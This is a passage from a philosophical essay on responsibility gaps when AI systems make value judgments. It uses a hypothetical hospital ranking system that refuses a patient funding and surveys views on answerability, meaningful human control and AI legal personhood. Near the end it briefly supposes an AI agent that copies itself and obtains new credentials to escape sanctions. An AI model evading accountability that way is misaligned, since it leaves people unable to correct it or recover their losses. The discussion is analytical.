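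Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. A gap is supposed to exist when blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if nobody can be blamed, blame is not fitting.

A defender of gaps could dispute the claim that reasons never call for the impossible, but the argument for keeping value judgments with people does not depend on disputing it. The argument is that the authority should not have put itself in a position where it could not give the patient an answer, whether or not blame is fitting. The director could have avoided that position when choosing the system, so avoiding it was not impossible.

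Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves recommend a similar duty. They think the real fault in a dangerous machine is a control gap, which exists exactly when the control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. The drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not, since the risk she posed to others was acceptable. A machine can have a control gap for years before anything goes wrong. The people who build and regulate it have a "duty of moral control", a second-order duty to make sure it can meet its first-order obligations. If people can have a duty to keep a machine able to meet its obligations, an authority can surely have a duty to keep itself able to answer its patients.

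There are several ways to close a control gap. Engineers might one day make the machine a moral agent, or they can give its operators better control over it. They can also build in limits, or regulators can restrict where the machine works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. The hospital authority could set aside part of its budget for rare diseases to limit the harm a bad ranking could do to those patients. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke took the account to mean that a machine becomes acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because people may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not the same flaws in a machine.

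They also object to using human beings as the measure of how much blame is fitting. Himmelreich's definition of a gap does this, because it depends on whether a person who did the same thing would be responsible. If a machine is not a moral agent, they say, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks something is missing when a young child escapes blame. That is a fair point about a weapon doing something no soldier would have done, but it is weaker in the funding case, where the comparison is with three real people who had the same job a few years ago and owed patients an answer. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed dividing the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is hard to find out who is to blame, and "control misalignments", where control is in the wrong place.

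### Answering without fault

Even if nobody is to blame for the refusal, somebody may still owe the patient an answer. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that when AI causes harm there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. He calls this responsibility abundance, and it follows from his account of strict answerability. On that account, it is enough to make people answerable for a harm that they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault.

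His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death and, like all drivers, had an obligation to guard against accidents, so he meets both clauses although he did nothing wrong. The child's parents may ask him what happened and what care he took, and he must reply. He might say only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control, but he is not entitled to tell them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

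To explain why not, Kiener turns to the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. If a father has reason to take his children to the beach today but cannot, he then has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in another way, or at least apologizing. The lorry driver took precautions to keep pedestrians safe, but they failed. The next best thing for him includes answering to the parents, because walking away would show contempt for them and add a second harm to the first.

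Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but he does not consider the argument conclusive, and others explain the case differently. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable at all, because the death does not reflect his judgment. On that view, the driver might still owe the parents kindness, and it would be kind to tell them what he saw. Kiener thinks the driver owes them more than a witness's report, because he must also justify his own conduct and assure them that he meant no harm. Most people would probably agree. Kiener (2025) devotes a book to the case, which he presents as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

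In Kiener's main example involving AI, an engineer, Carol, writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. The software sometimes mistakes a short break in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tires that save fuel but grip less well. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault, but he holds that both are answerable for the whole crash. Adding more people does not reduce anyone's share. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, or make it reasonable to ask someone else first, but it does not remove the duty.

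This helps with the funding case, because everyone's excuses there are defenses against blame, not against having to answer. Kiener's condition also limits how many people the patient can ask. The old panel members contributed to the ranking, but they can hardly have been obliged to guard against a use of their decisions that nobody had told them about. The same goes for members of the public who filled in the surveys. The engineers and the director meet both clauses of the condition.

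Kiener argues that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed as well as missing. He challenges critics who still see blame as missing to explain why anyone would need it once a fair practice of answering was in place. If an inquiry found that someone had been careless, people could still blame that person.

### Too many people to ask

An abundance of responsible people creates a practical dilemma. Nobody can question every engineer, tester, regulator and consultant who had a part in a system, but singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a similar difficulty, the problem of many hands, using the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. Nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them,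 and the designers had not fitted the lights the ship needed. Lauwaert and Oimann do not call this a responsibility gap because these people were responsible, even though it was very hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bore.

One way out of the dilemma is for someone to accept responsibility voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an army's robots do, including blame and punishment. They called this "blank check" responsibility. Kiener objects that nobody can become blameworthy by volunteering. A commander who volunteers is to blame only if she did something wrong, and in that case she would be to blame even if she had promised nothing.

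He thinks people can, however, volunteer to be answerable, either before or after the harm. Like a promise, this declaration gives another person a claim on the one who makes it, in this case the victim's claim to an explanation and an apology. She also gains some say in what happens next, because she can insist on that claim or let it go. Only people who helped build or use the system can make the declaration, since from a stranger it would mean little and might even be insulting. The declaration has a more modest role in his 2024 article, where the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and stepping forward allows people to single out one person for questioning without being unjust.

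The obvious weakness is that nobody has to volunteer. Institutions can address this by making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which Kiener considers fairer than making blame a condition, because answering is a lighter burden. Regulation can also create moral responsibilities where there were none before, according to a project page by Simpson at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Some statutes already place liability on those who deploy AI systems. The hospital authority could require the director, by contract, to answer every patient turned away because of the ranking. A patient would then at least know whom to write to, but the director would know no more about the patient's disease than before.

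### Control as a design standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in a way that engineers could use. They argue that control requires more than a person's presence, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, adapted from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions.

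Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behavior would change if the reasons or facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The authority's system could make a similar mistake. If the panel's files on rare diseases were thinner than the rest, the system might have learned to mark down diseases with thin files, and a test on ordinary cases would not reveal this.

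The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A weapon fails the condition if its programmers know its limits but think the officers are responsible, while the officers accept responsibility without knowing the limits. The hospital authority could meet the condition by training one manager to understand both the system and their responsibility for its effects. That manager would not have to watch the system work, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can control a system from a distance, for example through careful planning. They doubt, however, that military commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to control them this way.

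A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If an officer deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, in an attack she knows is unlawful, she controls the weapon and is culpable for the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for meaningful human control to address all four of the gaps they distinguish. They criticize both people who dismiss the gap as a false problem and people who expect a new law or technical tool alone to solve it.

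### The policy and the verdict

The patient could ask the director why the authority lets a system rank treatments, or why the system ranked her disease below another. The first question is about the policy and the second is about the verdict. The director can answer for the policy by pointing to the system's speed and consistency, but that does not answer the second question.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person knows that the method is random and must accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome. They are responsible for what follows and can answer for having tossed the coin, but they have no reasons to give for why it came up heads.

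Sometimes people are owed a justification only for the policy. Suppose the authority has too few doses of a vaccine and allocates them by lottery. A person who misses out may ask why there was a lottery, but she cannot sensibly ask why her number did not come up, because the draw involved no judgment about whose need was greater. A priority ranking does involve such a judgment, or at least the authority treats it as one when it refuses the patient because her disease ranked too low. If the authority wants to defend the ranking as it would defend a lottery, it has to stop telling patients that other people's needs come first.

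When one person delegates to another, someone can usually still answer both questions. A minister who has to defend a civil servant's decision can ask for her reasons, judge them and pass them on. The director cannot get reasons from the system in this way. So Nyholm's supervisor can answer for the goals she set and for letting the system run, but she may know no more than the patient about the verdict. Di Nucci may be right that the director keeps all the responsibility, but then the director still owes the patient an answer about the verdict and cannot give one.

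Simpson and Müller's account is almost entirely about policy. They observe that for some technologies a single case cannot show whether the product is good enough. If the malaria drug Mefloquine should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand, then one man's hallucinations do not show whether it meets that standard. The company can defend selling the drug, and might owe him compensation, even if it cannot explain why he was affected. Hallucinations are plainly bad, so regulators can count the cases and set a limit, but nobody can count wrong refusals without first judging the verdicts. A control gap raises the same problem, because someone must say which moral reasons the ranking should respond to before anyone can tell whether it does.

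Kiener's account gives the patient the strongest claim to a reply, but the reply may not contain what she wants. He distinguishes being answerable from being able to explain in detail what happened. This seems right for the lorry driver, because nobody decided that the child should die, so the parents are not asking for reasons for it. The authority, however, meant to refuse any treatment that ranked too low, and it will refuse the patient again next year unless something changes. If the director told her that he had done his best and that the ranking was beyond his control, she could reasonably ask why he was still following it.

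Kiener's second clause is also difficult to apply to the patient's case. The lorry driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people, and anyone can see that he hit someone. The authority's obligation can only be to guard against unjustified refusals, since its budget guarantees that there will be some refusals. The patient therefore has to show that the refusal was unjustified before she can use the clause, which she cannot do without the reasons she is asking for. Kiener gives only a sufficient condition, so the patient might have a claim on some other basis, such as the authority's legal duty to explain itself.

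Shoemaker's view fits the verdict better, because it ties answerability to the judgment a decision reflects. It also implies that nobody is answerable for the verdict if the ranking reflects nobody's judgment. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, reaches a similar conclusion about language. Löhr argues that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy does not explain who holds the commitments its statements create, and that the usual arguments against responsibility gaps do not work for chatbots. Walton, an independent writer, asks in *The Decision No One Authored* whether a person could have full power to override a system, and answer for the outcome, without being the author of the decision. The official who signs the patient's refusal letter seems to be in that position.

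Of these proposals, the tracking condition comes closest to providing an answer for the verdict. Engineers could rerun the ranking on an imaginary disease identical to the patient's except that another treatment existed for it. If the imaginary disease ranked lower, they would have evidence that the system gives weight to a lack of alternatives. With enough such tests, the official could tell the patient roughly which considerations had moved her disease up or down. If, after thinking about those considerations, the official agreed with how the system had weighed them, she could defend the verdict as her own. This weakens the fourth premise of the argument for human judgment, that nobody has access to the considerations behind a learned verdict.

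But tests like these help only if people are willing to judge the results. Someone has to decide whether a lack of alternatives should count, and whether it should count enough to put one disease above another. If the authority settled this in advance, its staff would have made the value judgment, as Oregon's commissioners did. If an official settled it afterwards, she would be repeating the panel's work for each patient who complained. Either way, the authority could answer only for the verdicts that a person had considered, and it probably bought the system so that nobody would have to consider most of them.

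## The reply that a gap is tolerable, or even welcome

The hospital authority could admit that nobody can answer for the refusal and still decline to bring back the panel. Some philosophers would support that decision. Friedman's overview of the debate, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, puts them in a separate category, between people who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps and people who worry about them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome.

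### Tragic choices

A tragic choice, in Danaher's sense, is a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so whoever decides has to sacrifice one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, seems to face such a choice. Some philosophers deny this, arguing that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so she never had to save both. Others say the conflict is settled because she should save whichever patient can expect more years of healthy life.

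Danaher follows the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams in thinking that the obligation to the other patient survives the decision. Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. In Danaher's examples, a man who thinks he married on a Friday gives up that belief entirely when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at a university in New York, he may still want to go to New York after choosing Aruba. Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in this respect, so a moral conflict leaves a "remainder" however people settle it.

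Danaher gives two reasons why this happens so often. Values such as freedom and health share no single scale, and people are not interchangeable, so nobody can fulfil a duty to one person by helping another. For readers who reject both reasons, he adds that uncertainty about how to rank values may be enough, because it leaves people wondering afterwards whether they chose well. Public decisions about scarce resources are often like this, and so is the panel's work.

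According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways, each with drawbacks. They can persuade themselves that the choice is not tragic. This illusion spares them distress and helps them decide, but it rewards ignorance and may collapse if they keep meeting the people who lost out. They can delegate the choice, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field they both claim. Delegation settles disputes, but it shifts the strain to somebody else, and people who delegate too much may lose the ability to work out for themselves what is right. Or they can make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which builds moral character but brings guilt. They may also face unfair blame, because other people easily forget that the alternative was bad too.

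Delegating to a machine burdens people less than delegating to other people because, Danaher assumes, present systems feel no distress about what they decide. That advantage disappears if people then hold whoever put the machine to use responsible for its decisions. If the hospital authority's director must answer for every refusal as though he had made it himself, he carries the burden that the panel used to carry. Danaher therefore thinks the gap has to stay open. In his view, much of the benefit comes before anything goes wrong, when people tell themselves and each other that the choice is not theirs to make.

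He limits the argument to tragic choices, and says people should delegate one only if they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. They also need to keep enough hard decisions for themselves to stay practiced at making them, and how many is enough will vary between societies and individuals.

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses content moderation as a case where the trade might be worth making. Human moderators look at traumatic posts so that other users don't have to, and an equally good algorithm would spare them. But most of that benefit does not depend on a responsibility gap, because the moderators' distress seems to come largely from what they see, and the company could still answer for every post its algorithm removed. The funding panel is a better test of Danaher's argument, because any distress its members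 felt came from having to choose.

### The decision to delegate

If the aim is to spare people from choosing, a lottery would do that without a learning system. The legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky defend drawing lots when the claims on both sides are equally strong and time is short. Danaher accepts this for cases such as three sailors on a sinking raft that might carry two. But he thinks people want some weighing of reasons when the claims are unequal, or when there are too many considerations for a human mind to take in. His example is dividing money among hospital systems or medical technologies.

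Di Nucci holds that whoever decides to delegate keeps all the responsibility. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the choice itself. It can be right to send a land dispute to an arbitrator, for example, even if the arbitrator then divides the land badly. He also argues that perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when no machine is involved, because it is unfair to blame people for failing to solve a problem that may have no solution. If so, delegating the choice to a machine would not remove any responsibility worth keeping.

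This argument is persuasive about blame. It would be cruel to punish a panel member for choosing between two sick people. But Kiener's lorry driver was blameless too, and on Kiener's account he still owed the child's parents an answer. Williams's idea of a remainder supports the same conclusion. If the obligation to the woman with the rare disease remains after the refusal, the authority still owes her something, and an honest explanation seems the least it could offer. Replacing the panel removes the people who would have felt that obligation but leaves the obligation unmet. The comparison with the farmers also fails here, because they agreed to arbitration and can ask the arbitrator why the boundary runs where it does.

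Danaher's position might also suit people who want to escape responsibility that they ought to bear. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this agency laundering. Someone who does it obscures their own moral responsibility by having a technology or process take an action, and lets this stop others from demanding an account of bad results. Danaher reports their example of an automated system at Facebook that helped people place antisemitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility for what had happened, although it controlled the system and profited from the advertisements.

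Danaher answers that laundering responsibility is a problem only where someone ought to have been responsible, which is not the case in a genuine tragic choice. To catch false claims of tragedy, he wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether the benefits of delegating it outweigh the loss of human agency. If serious and unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate those harmed without making any individual liable.

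But a discussion held beforehand cannot show which refusals will turn out to be tragic. If the ranking places the patient's disease low because its files contained little information, refusing her is a mistake, but the letter would read the same as one reporting a painful and defensible choice. To tell the difference, she would need to know why she was refused.

Danaher thinks it can be better not to spell such reasons out, and says so in reply to the objection that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. In 2016, ProPublica reported that a program some American states used in bail and parole decisions to predict reoffending gave Black defendants mistakenly high scores more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that a system generally cannot meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once. Whoever writes such a program has to choose between the standards explicitly,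 whereas a judge can leave the choice vague.

Danaher accepts that designers can build systems that expose such choices. But they can also build opaque ones, and he counts opacity as a possible advantage for tragic choices because it makes delegation less burdensome. This is hard to reconcile with his condition that people be confident that the system engages with the trade-offs. An authority that cannot see how its system weighs rare diseases has little reason to be confident of that. Opacity also shifts part of the burden to the patient, who goes without an explanation so that officials can have an easier conscience.

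### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps without relying on tragic choices. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, they imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who qualifies for financial aid. The two are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes, including denying aid to people who qualify. An official who makes such a mistake is responsible for a wrong.

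Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they argue that becoming a wrongdoer is bad for the official, both in itself and because it may bring guilt and punishment. They ask readers to imagine a parent who learns that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, have injured each other in a fight. One attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody knows which. The parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody could ever find out. So the government has some reason to choose the machine, because it saves officials from becoming wrongdoers.

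Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason, which others may outweigh. Only the officials benefit. The applicants are as likely to lose their money as before, and they have fewer people to complain to. The reason also applies to a machine that only takes measurements, whenever a wrong measurement would deprive someone of what they should have, so it is not specific to value judgments.

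### What harm a gap does

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges critics to say when gaps occur and what is bad about them. He takes responsibility to mean that someone can justly be blamed or praised. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee the risks to bystanders is to blame if it injures one of them, however unpredictable the vehicle is. She is even more clearly to blame if she ignores a high risk she knows about or wants to cause harm. So gaps can occur only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice, and Königs thinks that nobody has described those cases precisely.

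This constraint resolves much of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about incentives, because people who expect blame for carelessness still have a reason to take care. They may also have to pay damages, and Königs suggests it might be fair to demand payment even from someone blameless. He admits it is hard to say how much care a new and unpredictable technology requires, so people will sometimes get too much blame and sometimes too little. The right amount of care is even harder to determine for value judgments. The authority was arguably careless if it tested its system only on common diseases, but nobody can say what a test on rare diseases should have shown without first deciding how much those diseases matter.

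Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument about war. The accepted rules require armies to attack only military targets, to keep foreseen harm to civilians in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means feasible. Whether an army follows these rules doesn't depend on whether anyone is responsible for the deaths, and Königs sees no good case for adding a rule that someone must be responsible. Sparrow thinks that killing without anyone responsible shows contempt for the enemy. Königs replies that what such killing expresses is a matter of convention and matters little compared with a single human life. Governments could show respect in other ways, such as monuments or an occasional minute of silence.

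A monument would not help the patient, who is alive and wants the authority to change its mind. An explanation would show her respect and also let her point out that the ranking had ignored the lack of any other treatment. Königs treats responsibility as a matter of blame, so his argument does not cover using an explanation to challenge a decision. He considers the wish to have someone to blame, and finds it odd to want more blameworthiness in the world just to satisfy that wish. The patient could agree with him and still send her letter, because she wants the decision changed.

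In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) replies that Königs's position is incoherent. He argues that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody, because responsibility is a good thing and "gap" means that it is missing. He adds that if Matthias had called the gap a "responsibility problem" instead, nobody could have accepted that it existed and denied that it was a problem.

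Much of this dispute is over how to define a responsibility gap. Königs notes that if the definition includes a legitimate demand for responsibility, he will deny that gaps exist, and Champagne would count that as progress. Da Silva's definition doesn't include such a demand. It measures a gap against robust intuitions about how much responsibility there should be, so if those intuitions are mistaken, a gap could exist and do no harm.

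Champagne's other objection is stronger. Königs expects engineers to foresee and limit risks, but Champagne thinks nobody can do this for a machine that truly makes its own decisions. His example is the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that choose their own direction. He asks whether anyone would issue it to police officers. Presumably nobody would, which suggests that issuing it would be careless. Königs already accepts that careless people are to blame.

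Champagne wants companies to publicly accept real consequences for what such machines do before releasing them, because afterwards they can say they did not cause it. The hospital authority could not say this, because its ranking has no effect on patients until officials act on it. Champagne would treat the patient's grievance as real, but he could not tell her who should answer it unless someone had agreed in advance to be answerable.

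### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has opened a gap. In Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible; if they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, the demand for someone to blame is illegitimate and nothing is missing. Danaher regards this as compatible with his own view, and adds that the absence of a legitimate demand can be a good thing.

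Tigard's reasoning suits Da Silva's example of the storm that destroys a house. The funding case differs because people chose to give the system a job that three people used to do. There may be nobody the patient can fittingly be angry at, but she is right to address her question to the body that refused her. Even if she blames nobody, she still lacks a reply.

### Working without blame

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) accepts that AI leaves responsibility gaps but doubts that the practice of blaming people deserves protection. According to Gogoshin, blame is mainly meant to make people behave responsibly and to get them to repair the harm they have done. It often fails at both. Research on addiction suggests that blame makes it harder for people to change. Someone who fears blame may learn to avoid it without coming to care about the harm, like a driver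 who keeps to the speed limit only to escape a fine. Many offenders also come from such disadvantaged backgrounds that they cannot make amends, and they are then blamed more for not doing so.

Gogoshin takes two examples of an alternative from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota once fired assembly-line workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars left the factory with multiple defects. The company later began to welcome reports of small problems and look for their deeper causes, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller reports that errors also fell dramatically after air traffic control made a similar change. Both case histories are brief, and other changes may have contributed to the improvements.

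Both examples depend on people giving honest accounts of what went wrong. A Toyota worker who no longer feared for his job could say what had happened at his station and why, so removing blame made him more willing to answer for his work. The authority's system cannot report doubts about how it treats rare diseases, and the staff do not know enough to report them either. Defects are also easier to agree on in a car factory, where everyone can see that a door does not fit, than in the authority's rankings, where people dispute whether a disease ranks too low.

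Gogoshin would have people take control before a system is used. Everyone with a legitimate stake in it should endorse its use, knowing what it does and how often it errs. Their consent should depend on how necessary the system is and how far it serves the public interest. They would then share responsibility for the consequences and treat mistakes as opportunities for improvement. Patient groups could take part in this process for the ranking, and might insist on some protection for rare diseases. But the woman in the funding case may have been healthy when the groups met. Their consent would not count as hers, and their endorsement of the whole system would not explain to her why it ranked her disease so low.

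### Being responsible and being held responsible

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace these disagreements to a dispute much older than learning machines. Philosophers used to assume that some people are responsible for what they do because they have capacities such as control, and that others should hold them responsible because they are. Many read P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) as reversing this order. On that reading, responsibility consists of resentment, gratitude and similar reactions, and someone is responsible because others hold them responsible.

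Oimann and Tollon sorted seven writers by whether they discuss responsibility in terms of capacities, such as control and autonomy, or people's practices. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who believe in gaps, focus on capacities. So do Danaher, Himmelreich and Steven Kraaijeveld, whom Oimann and Tollon count as skeptics about gaps, although they base their reading of Danaher on a 2016 article and his later argument requires gaps to exist. The other two, Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, start from practices and find no gap. These different starting points help to explain why the sides fail to address each other's arguments. A lack of control seems decisive to Sparrow, whereas Tigard regards the practice of responsibility as flexible enough to adapt.

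If being responsible comes first, the patient's indignation is at best evidence that someone is responsible for the refusal, and whether anyone is depends on who had enough control and knowledge. If the practice of holding people responsible comes first, she is in a strong position at present, at least in England, where health bodies already have to give written reasons for many such refusals. But practices change, and after a generation of rankings patients might no longer expect reasons. It would then be hard to say what the authority had failed to provide.

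Defenders of the practice-first view usually add that a reaction must be fitting, so public opinion alone could not make young children responsible. They would need to explain why a demand for reasons is still fitting once people have stopped making it.

Psychological experiments raise another problem for that view. Oimann and Tollon cite a growing number of studies in which people attribute moral responsibility to robots and are willing to blame them. If such reactions help determine who is responsible, philosophers like Tigard must take seriously the idea that the patient should hold the ranking system itself responsible.

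## The reply that AI systems could answer for themselves

Holding the ranking system responsible makes sense only if it could answer for its verdicts as the panel members did. It would have to give the reasons that actually produced a verdict and change the verdict when someone raised a sound challenge. A sanction would also have to leave the system worse off. If a machine could meet these conditions, the argument for human judgment would lose its premise that learning systems are not the sort of agent that can answer.

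The authority's present system falls far short of this because it only produces a list. But the authority could replace it with a language model that ranks the treatments, writes to every patient it turns down and reads their replies.

### The comparison with companies

People already hold some nonhuman entities responsible, such as companies, courts and states, and List (2021) builds his case on these in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has internal states that represent how things are, internal states that set its goals, and the ability to act on both. Well-organized companies fit this definition, and he thinks sophisticated AI systems do too. He also suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

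Many animals are intentional agents too, and nobody holds them responsible for what they do. List therefore adds three conditions. The agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the information it needs to judge them, and have enough control to choose between them. An agent that doesn't meet these conditions does not become responsible just because society needs someone to blame. List points out that a hurricane does not become responsible for the enormous damage it does, even if hardly any person is to blame.

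Companies can meet the conditions because they have ethics committees, compliance departments and other procedures for deciding what is permissible. List calls such bodies "conversable", the philosopher Philip Pettit's word, meaning that outsiders can challenge their actions with moral reasons and get a justification back. He sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be conversable, though he did not think any existing system was. He thinks an entity needs consciousness, or the potential for it, to have rights for its own sake, but not to be responsible.

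List describes two ways to build a machine with moral capacities. Engineers can program explicit constraints, which are easier to check but very hard to write, or they can train the machine on a database of moral decisions and let it extend the pattern to new cases. The hospital authority used almost exactly the second method, with the panel's decisions as the database, and the patient still cannot argue with the result. A system can reproduce moral verdicts without being conversable, so this kind of training does not by itself produce the agent List has in mind.

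He proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Where that is unrealistic, he suggests making owners or operators liable for any harm, regardless of fault. He writes that nobody should escape the consequences of a decision on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". Simpson and Müller, by contrast, would accept a responsibility gap if the technology were safe enough.

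*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that transferring responsibility to a representative can plausibly fill a gap only if it relies on group responsibility that is justified separately. That seems right about the funding case. If the authority names an employee as the system's representative, the patient has someone to write to, but the employee's duty to reply comes from the authority's own responsibility for refusing the patient funding.

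One can also accept List's demand and fill the gap with people. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumor is malignant but defers to a program that is usually more accurate than he is. The program is wrong, and the patient dies. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and software companies each to voluntarily take on some of the responsibility, although none of them is strictly to blame. The radiologist could at least say what he saw on the X-ray and why he deferred, while an official who had never formed a view about the patient's disease could explain less.

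### Someone to sue

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers because doing so is useful. It sets aside the question of what an AI system must be like to count as a person. Lawmakers can separate these rights and duties, so a system might have a duty to pay damages without having a vote or any claim to be conscious.

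Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is in another country, hidden behind shell companies. Courts therefore allow a claimant to sue the ship itself, and if the owner does not appear, they can have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes a loss years later. Under their proposal, the injured party could sue the agent, and a court could take its funds or halt its software.

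They consider the simpler rule that every such agent must have a human or corporate owner or guardian, and expect it to fail too often. Guardians disappear, and owners die, hide, or argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. So the agent needs its own address for claims, such as an entry in a register.

Making an AI system answerable is useful when people can find nobody else to hold responsible, but the patient already knows which body refused her, and it has an office and a budget. Giving the ranking system legal personhood and a compensation fund might make it easier for her to collect money, which would help with liability. She would still not know why her disease ranked so low, and that is the gap that troubles her.

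### Nothing to lose

Sparrow doubted that machines could be punished because he thought punishment requires suffering. Leibo and colleagues focus instead on what sanctions achieve. Sanctions deter others, take a faulty agent out of operation, correct its behavior, and can satisfy people's wish for justice. On deterrence, they cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, and that granting them property would give courts something to take away.

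Deterrence of this kind requires only that a system's behavior depend on what it expects to lose, not that the system be able to suffer. However, the designers determine whether its behavior depends on this. A fine would have no effect on a ranking system trained only to predict the panel's decisions, however much money was in its account. Even a system that did respond to losses might escape them, because an agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the directors of a failed firm start a new one to escape the old firm's debts. Leibo and colleagues would counter this with permanent identities, deposits that an agent forfeits for violations, and records of which agents created which.

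Satisfying the victim is harder. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument that punishing a machine can meet a psychological need for justice. But if Sparrow is right about suffering, a victim who feels satisfied is mistaken about what happened to the machine. The patient in the funding case would probably care more about correction, and engineers can correct a system without punishing it. They could retrain it to give more weight to a lack of alternatives. But people would then have decided that the old ranking was wrong, and the patient could ask them why.

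### A shield for the makers

In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they cause. Critics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, saw this as an attempt by manufacturers to absolve themselves of responsibility. In reply, List argues that legal personhood for companies does not excuse their directors, and that the people who design, authorize or operate an AI system would similarly stay responsible for their part in what it does.

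The reply shows that personhood need not shield anyone, but lawmakers could easily write it so that it did. Leibo and colleagues suggest adapting the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set up so that a slave could do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of the fund. A modern version would require AI agents to hold registered capital or insurance. If the hospital authority's liability for its ranking were limited to a fixed sum it had set aside, patients would bear any loss above that sum, and the authority would know in advance the most that its mistakes could cost it.

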